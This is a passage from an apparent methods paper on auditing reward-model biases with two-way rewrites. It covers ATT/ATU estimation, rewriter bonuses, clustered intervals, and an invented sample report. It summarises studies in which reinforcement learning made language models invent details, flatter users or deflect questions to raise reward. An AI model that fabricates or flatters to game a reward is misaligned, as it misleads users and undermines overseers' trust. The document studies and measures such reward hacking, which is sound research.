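Each estimated effect compares two texts that have gone through the rewriter once, so drift from a second rewrite cannot affect it.

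The table gives invented scores for four situations with the same gap. In the first, every rewrite gets a 0.15 bonus. In the second, two hedges lower the score by 0.5 in responses that originally had none, but by 0.8 in responses that originally had two. In the third, the ordinary instruction adds only one hedge, which lowers the score by 0.5, while two hedges would lower it by 0.8. In the fourth, whenever the rewriter adds hedges, it also adds a useful detail that raises the score by 0.3.

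| | Polish | Different sources | Different amounts | Added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $u_c$ | 2.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $u_2$ | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| $u_+$ | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| $u_s$ | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| $h$ | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| $h_c$ | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| $h_0$ and $h_-$ | 2.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
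| $h_s$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Gap** | **+0.30** | **+0.30** | **+0.30** | **+0.30** |
| Difference in effects | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Control shifts | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount of hedging | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Gap with scripted edits | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary audit scores only $u$, $u_+$, $h$ and $h_-$, and the columns for different sources, different amounts and added detail are identical for those four texts. Adding exactly two hedges distinguishes different amounts from the other two explanations. Only the script distinguishes different sources from added detail, because the control rewrite doesn't include the extra detail.

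The scripted edits also guard against a problem that affects even the double rewrite. If hedges lower scores more in polished prose, the rewriter's polish can hide a difference between two groups. The scripted edits measure the effect in the original prose, so a gap that appears with the script but not in the difference between the rewriter's effects would point to this problem.

Because both answers come from the same prompt, any difference in effects comes from the answers themselves, such as whether they are correct. To measure how much the mix of prompts adds to the difference, the auditor can repeat the experiment on an ordinary sample and compare results. If the ordinary instruction leaves hedges behind, the error appears in the term for the amount of hedging, and the auditor can count the hedges to see whether the rewriter added too few or removed too few.

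Six rewrites for each of 300 prompts, or 1,800 in total, would cost about $2 at the price Reber and colleagues paid for film reviews. Precision is more of a constraint than cost. In the ten HH-RLHF responses, the part of the gap that remained after a second rewrite had a standard error of about 0.016. With 50 times as many responses in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.002, small enough to detect a remaining part as large as the 0.0158 in that sample.

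A control shift can be statistically insignificant even when the bonus isn't zero, especially in a small sample. Zhang and Yang report that their null results for compression and hedge removal rule out effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. An auditor can report a similar limit for each term, and should decide in advance how small a term must be to count as negligible.

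## How to report effects measured in one or both directions

Several recent studies edit responses in only one direction, or edit in both but report a number from which readers can't recover the two separate shifts. To use such a number, readers need to know which responses it covers and which two texts the study compared.

### What existing studies measure

In their search for reward model biases, Wang and colleagues measured only the effect of adding an attribute, treating each original text as the version without it. This works if the originals rarely have the attribute, so they used GPT-5-mini to check how often each one appeared. Eleven of their 17 candidate biases appeared in 6% of the originals or fewer, but the other six were more common. The table gives five examples.

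| Attribute | Originals that have it | Rewrites that have it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 0.0% | 99.2% | 99.2 |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | 1.6% | 98.4% | 96.8 |
| Claim to have run a search | 14.8% | 96.0% | 81.2 |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 33.1% | 99.9% | 66.8 |
| Long, multi-sentence bullet points | 29.7% | 77.3% | 47.6 |

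If an attribute has the same effect $\tau$ in every response, no response loses it in rewriting, and nothing else changes, then the mean shift is $\tau$ times the difference in the last column. For long bullet points that difference is 0.476, so the measured shift would be less than half the true effect. Dividing by 0.476 would correct this, but it would also roughly double any rewriter bonus, so it is safe only when the bonus is known to be small.

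For rare attributes, the result is close to the ATU plus the bonus. It gives no information about the ATT, because the audit never removed the attribute from any text.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the double rewrite. GPT-4o answers a query, amplifies one of five features in its answer (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness), and then reverses the change. Since the first rewrite always adds the feature, this is the half of RATE that estimates the ATU. The estimate is strictly an ATU only if the first answer lacked the feature. GPT-4o may well have already used a list, for example, and the comparison would then be between more structure and less.

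They used 100 queries per feature and report two rates. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the amplified version. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of three human judges. Skew was 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the features.

Neither rate measures how many points a feature adds to a score. Miscalibration measures how often the reward models disagree with people, so it can be low even for a feature the models strongly favour, if people favour it too. Structure had the highest reported skew, but the reward models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of the structure pairs. With jargon, the reward models preferred the amplified version in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 20.9%.

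The instructions also affect what the comparison means. To reverse vagueness, GPT-4o had to explain one aspect of the topic in more depth, which doesn't restore the original answer. The printed instruction for reversing structure duplicates the one for sycophancy, telling GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This is probably an error in the appendix, not the experiment, because a skew of 89.5% would be surprising if both versions were equally structured. Reporting how often the feature was present after each rewrite would show whether the rewrites changed it as intended.

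Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, work in the opposite direction. They use rules to strip formatting, surplus length, confident tone and repetition from the response that people chose, and leave the rejected response alone. They then record the absolute change in the difference between the two scores. The rejected response's score cancels, so for a chosen response $y^+$ and its stripped version $y^{\text{cf}}$ the change is

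$$\big|R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^{\text{cf}})\big|.$$

The absolute change is the size of a removal shift without its sign. If removing a cue raises half the scores by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5, the mean shift is zero but the mean absolute change is 0.5. The mean absolute change therefore measures how unstable the scores are, which suits its use in giving less weight to unstable pairs in training, but it does not estimate the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).

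It also covers only responses that people preferred, and a check discards stripped versions that share too few words with the original (under 55% for ordinary text and under 85% for mathematics). *DynaCF* reports a "flip rate" too, but its formula counts every pair in which the stripped response scores below the rejected one, so a pair that the reward model ranked wrongly before the edit would count as a flip even if the edit changed nothing.

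Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), edits in both directions. It improves weaker answers and worsens stronger ones, each along one attribute, such as factuality. The results serve as training pairs, and the paper reports benchmark accuracy rather than average effects. Averaging over the final training pairs would not recover those effects either. Crome keeps only the pairs that a baseline reward model ranked wrongly or with little confidence, so the average would understate that model's response to the attribute.

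The direction of editing may also matter in training. Crome labels its improved rewrites as winners and its worsened rewrites as losers, so rewritten text appears among both. Bharadwaj et al. and He et al. correct reward models by having GPT-4o add a bias to the rejected response and leaving the chosen one unchanged, so the rewritten text in their new pairs is always the loser. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise GPT-4o's style along with the bias, though this is an inference from the design, not a reported result.

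### One estimate, two, or the full split

An auditor who has measured both directions can report a single pooled ATE, the ATT and ATU separately, or both raw shifts with all the information needed to explain why they differ.

A pooled ATE is the easiest estimate to read and to compare across reward models, and Reber and colleagues use it in their main charts. If the audited responses resemble the ones the reward model will score in use, it also measures how much the attribute matters on average.

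The trouble comes when the auditor has rewritten each response only once. A positive bonus then raises the estimated effect in responses that lack the attribute and lowers it in the rest. If a share $p$ of responses has the attribute and every rewrite earns the same bonus $b$, the pooled estimate is on average

$$\text{ATE} + \big[(1-p) - p\big]\,b = \text{ATE} + (1-2p)\,b.$$

The error is the bonus × (the share of responses lacking the attribute − the share having it). The table shows how this error changes the measured effect when the true effect is 0.20 in every response and the bonus is 0.15.

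| Share of responses with the attribute | Error | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.96b$ | 0.34 |
| 10% | $0.8b$ | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 90% | $-0.8b$ | 0.08 |

Two auditors could study the same reward model with the same rewriter and report effects that differ by a factor of four, only because the attribute was rare in one auditor's dataset and common in the other's.

A balanced sample removes the error, but it changes what the auditor is estimating. In the hedging example from the start, the ATT was −0.9, the ATU was −1.5, and one in five responses contained hedging. The ATE was therefore −1.38, whereas a balanced sample would give −1.2. The auditor could weight the two groups back to their natural shares, but that would bring back an error of $0.6b$. No weights remove both problems unless the ATT and ATU are equal.

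Reporting the ATT and ATU separately shows any difference between them. Reber and colleagues advise that "thought should be given to which is most relevant to the question at hand". However, one of the two estimates often rests on few responses. If 2% of 5,000 responses contain flattery, the ATT estimate uses only those 100. Drift between the first and second rewrites also pushes the two double-rewrite estimates in opposite directions, so a difference between them may come from the drift.

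The full split consists of the two raw shifts, their sum, the double-rewrite ATT and ATU, and the two round-trip residuals. It requires one extra rewrite per response and several more table rows, but readers can calculate any of the shorter summaries from it, whereas they can't calculate the full split from a shorter summary. The best default is probably to choose one headline estimate before scoring anything, based on what the result is for, and to print the full split beneath it.

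An auditor who measured only one direction can still publish a useful result by labeling it an add shift or a removal shift, since reversing the sign of one doesn't give the other.

### Matching the estimate to its use

If most of a language model's outputs contain no flattery, the relevant effect for reinforcement learning is the ATU, the average change in those outputs' scores if flattery were added. A positive ATU is a warning that training may add flattery. The ATT is the average effect of flattery on the scores of the few outputs that already contain it.

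*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that training makes a behavior more common when the reward model scores it higher. The paper tested two small language models with questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, a reward model built on Qwen scored answers with invented details 0.46 or 0.73 standard deviations above honest expressions of uncertainty, depending on which language model wrote them. Training against this reward model raised the share of invented answers from 83% to 97% in one model and from 95% to 100% in the other. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion earned about the same reward as not agreeing, and it became little or no more common. These are score differences between natural responses rather than ATUs, but they suggest that such differences are a fair guide to which behaviors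 training will make more common.

The same experiment also shows how the guide can fail. A second reward model, built on Llama, had no preference for or against invented details in the Qwen language model's starting outputs (a difference of 0.00), so an auditor would have predicted no change. But after training against this reward model, the language model invented details in only 17% of cases instead of 83%, and the reward model now scored invented details about half a standard deviation lower than the alternative. The alternative had changed because the language model had learned during training to deflect questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

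An effect can also change during training. Wang, Du and colleagues used scripts to strip formatting from outputs at different stages and measure how much it contributed to "rent", the part of a score that two stronger reward models did not support. For one pairing of language model and reward model, formatting accounted for −20% of the rent gained by step 100, meaning that removing it increased the rent. By step 600 it accounted for +35%. An early removal result may therefore not apply to the finished model.

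The average effect can change with the mix of outputs, even if the reward model stays the same. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) added comments to short programs without changing what the code did. The comments raised a reward model's score by 0.083 for correct code and by 0.154 for buggy code. If half the programs are correct, the average gain is 0.119; if 90% are, it is 0.090. An ATU measured on a weak language model's code could therefore be too high for a stronger model's code.

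Finally, a language model has to produce an attribute before training can reinforce it. Wang and colleagues note that some of the biases they study may be too far from normal output for a language model to learn, and triple spacing is a plausible example. Reber and colleagues also say it is unclear how an effect on the reward translates into the behaviour of a model trained on it. An ATU is a good reason to watch for an attribute during training, but it doesn't predict how often the attribute will appear.

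The ATT is suited to questions about outputs that already have the attribute. A developer who wants to remove flattery from a set of existing answers can expect their scores to change by −ATT on average. If the ATT is positive, removal lowers the scores but may not lower quality, because the reward model may have overvalued the flattery. The ATT is also useful when the reward model penalizes an attribute, such as hedging. Training can then raise the reward by removing hedges from outputs that have them, and the ATT measures the potential gain.

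The raw removal shift is better than any corrected estimate in one case, when the rewriter used in the audit will also be used in production. Suppose a company will use the same rewriter to remove flattery from every answer before scoring it. The rewriter will also polish those answers, as it did in the audit. If removing the flattery lowers the score by 0.3 points and the polish raises it by 0.2, scores will fall by 0.1. An estimate that excludes the polish would wrongly predict a fall of 0.3.

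For comparing reward models, the ATE is usually enough, provided that every model scores the same originals and the same rewrites.

### Units and win rates

Reber and colleagues compare reward models with different scales using Cohen's *d*, an average difference divided by a standard deviation. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for testing how robust reward models are to typos, format changes and similar disturbances, uses the standard deviation of the paired differences. This is a sensible way to measure how consistent a single effect is, but it can make two effects of equal size look different. Suppose adding a list raises scores by an average of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing one lowers them by an average of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Dividing each average shift by its own standard deviation gives 1.0 and −0.5.

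An auditor should therefore divide both shifts by the same number. Wang, Du and colleagues standardise every reward model's scores using one fixed set of reference outputs, which also allows comparisons across a training run. For models trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the spread of scores within prompts is a better divisor than the overall spread, because any offset between prompts is arbitrary. An auditor can estimate the spread within prompts by scoring several responses to each prompt.

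Win rates avoid the problem of units but discard the sizes of the shifts. Suppose adding an attribute raises 80% of scores by 1.0 and lowers the rest by 0.1, while removing it lowers 80% of scores by 0.2 and raises the rest by 0.1. Both edits succeed 80% of the time, yet the mean shifts are +0.78 and −0.14. Win rates can also differ when the mean shifts are equal and opposite. If the list shifts in the previous example follow a normal distribution, additions succeed 84% of the time and removals 69%.

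We can't conclude anything definite about the gap from whether the success rates are equal. A win rate gives some information about the size of a difference, but only relative to the spread. If the differences are normally distributed, a win rate of 60.1% means that the average difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but converting that to points requires knowing the standard deviation.

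If a judge only picks a winner, the effect can only be reported as a win rate. When Wang and colleagues had rewriters add false details to answers about made-up events, the reward model's score rose by 2.52 points on average, and a language model judge preferred the altered version in 15.6% of pairs. These figures show that the two models disagree, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Win rates are also useful for best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking of the candidates matters. In other cases, win rates should be reported in addition to mean shifts.

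### Intervals and a test of the gap

Responses to the same prompt often shift by similar amounts, so 1,000 shifts from 200 prompts contain less information than 1,000 shifts from separate prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error that allows for this, taken from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Let $d_{i,c}$ be the shift for response $i$ to prompt $c$ minus the mean of all $n$ shifts. Counting each pair of responses to the same prompt once,

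$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i<j} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}.$$

The added term is positive when shifts for responses to the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the mean. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $r$ between their shifts, including the term multiplies the variance by about $1+(m-1)r$. For five responses and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, and an auditor who ignored the grouping by prompt would report a standard error 42% too small. Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

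Resampling is easier than the formula when there are many quantities to report. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, instead of single observations. For an audit, each draw should take a prompt with all its responses and all their rewrites, including those by different rewriters. The auditor recalculates the shifts, the gap, the double-rewrite estimates and the residuals for each resample, then uses the middle 95% of each quantity's values as its interval. Drawing whole prompts also accounts for the dependence between shifts when a prompt supplies both additions and removals.

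Pairing also affects the width of the interval. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to correct their biases and report that the skew for structure fell by 10.0 points, with an interval from a fall of 20.2 to a rise of 0.2. They calculated this interval as if the results before and after fine-tuning came from two separate samples. If both came from the same 100 pairs, as the design implies, an interval based on the change in each pair would probably be narrower and might exclude zero.

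A report should test the difference in size between the two shifts directly. Suppose adding the attribute shifts the score by +0.30, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.50, and removing it shifts the score by −0.15, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.05. The difference in size is +0.15, and if the two samples are independent, its interval runs from −0.13 to +0.43. That interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference, even though the interval for adding the attribute excludes zero and the interval for removing it doesn't.

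Zang and colleagues test for an effect by repeatedly flipping the signs of the paired differences at random to see how large an average would arise by chance. Applied to the add shifts, this tests whether adding the attribute changes the score, but not whether adding it changes the score more than removing it does. The simplest test for a gap between the two effects is whether the gap's resampled interval excludes zero.

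Their decision rule is worth copying, though. They conclude that a reward model has a problem only if the result is statistically significant and the effect exceeds a margin chosen by the user. The margin matters because, with enough responses, even a gap of 0.01 becomes significant.

To claim practically no gap, an auditor should also fix a margin in advance and show that the 90% interval lies entirely inside it, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes running the whole analysis on a comparison with no true effect. An auditor could do this by randomly splitting the prompts used for additions into two halves and comparing their add shifts. Over many splits, about 95% of the 95% intervals for the difference should include zero. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow.

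An audit of 20 attributes in both directions involves at least 40 tests, and some will give significant results by chance. The correction for multiple tests should cover every attribute and direction tried, including those left out of the final table.

### A sample report

The sample below covers hedging in an imaginary reward model. Every number in it is invented.

The audit used four responses from one language model to each of 500 prompts. Of the 2,000 responses, 400 (20%) contained hedges. One rewriter changed the hedging in every response and then changed it back. Before scoring, the auditors chose the ATT as the headline estimate because they wanted to know whether training would remove hedges from outputs that now have them. They also decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.15 points between the ATU and the ATT as negligible.

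| Quantity | Points | 95% interval | Within-prompt standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ATT, two rewrites (headline)** | −0.54 | −0.63 to −0.45 | −0.42 |
| ATU, two rewrites | −0.52 | −0.57 to −0.47 | −0.40 |
| ATE, two rewrites | −0.52 | −0.57 to −0.48 | −0.40 |
| Add shift, one rewrite | −0.42 | −0.47 to −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Removal shift, one rewrite | +0.66 | +0.57 to +0.75 | +0.51 |
| Add-remove gap | +0.24 | +0.14 to +0.34 | +0.18 |
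| Part from ATU minus ATT | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Part from residual, unhedged originals | +0.10 | +0.07 to +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Part from residual, hedged originals | +0.12 | +0.07 to +0.17 | +0.09 |

> Hedging lowers the score by about half a point in both hedged and unhedged responses, where one within-prompt standard deviation is 1.3 points. The 90% interval for the difference between ATU and ATT, computed by resampling whole prompts, runs from −0.06 to +0.10, inside the margin. Adding hedges lowered the score in 70% of responses, and removing them raised it in 80%. Removing hedges shifts scores more than adding them mainly because the rewriter also makes other changes, which raise scores by about 0.1 points in both directions. Control rewrites that left the hedging alone raised scores by 0.11 points in unhedged responses and 0.12 in hedged ones. Naturally hedged responses contained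 1.8 hedges on average, and the rewriter added 1.7. After removal, 4% of responses still hedged. In a hand check of 100 responses from each group, 1 labelled unhedged contained a hedge and 3 labelled hedged did not. Removing hedges from similar outputs with this rewriter should raise scores by about 0.66 points, of which roughly 0.12 has nothing to do with hedging. Training against this reward model will probably discourage hedging, but the audit does not show how fast, or whether the language model would replace its hedges with confident answers or with refusals.
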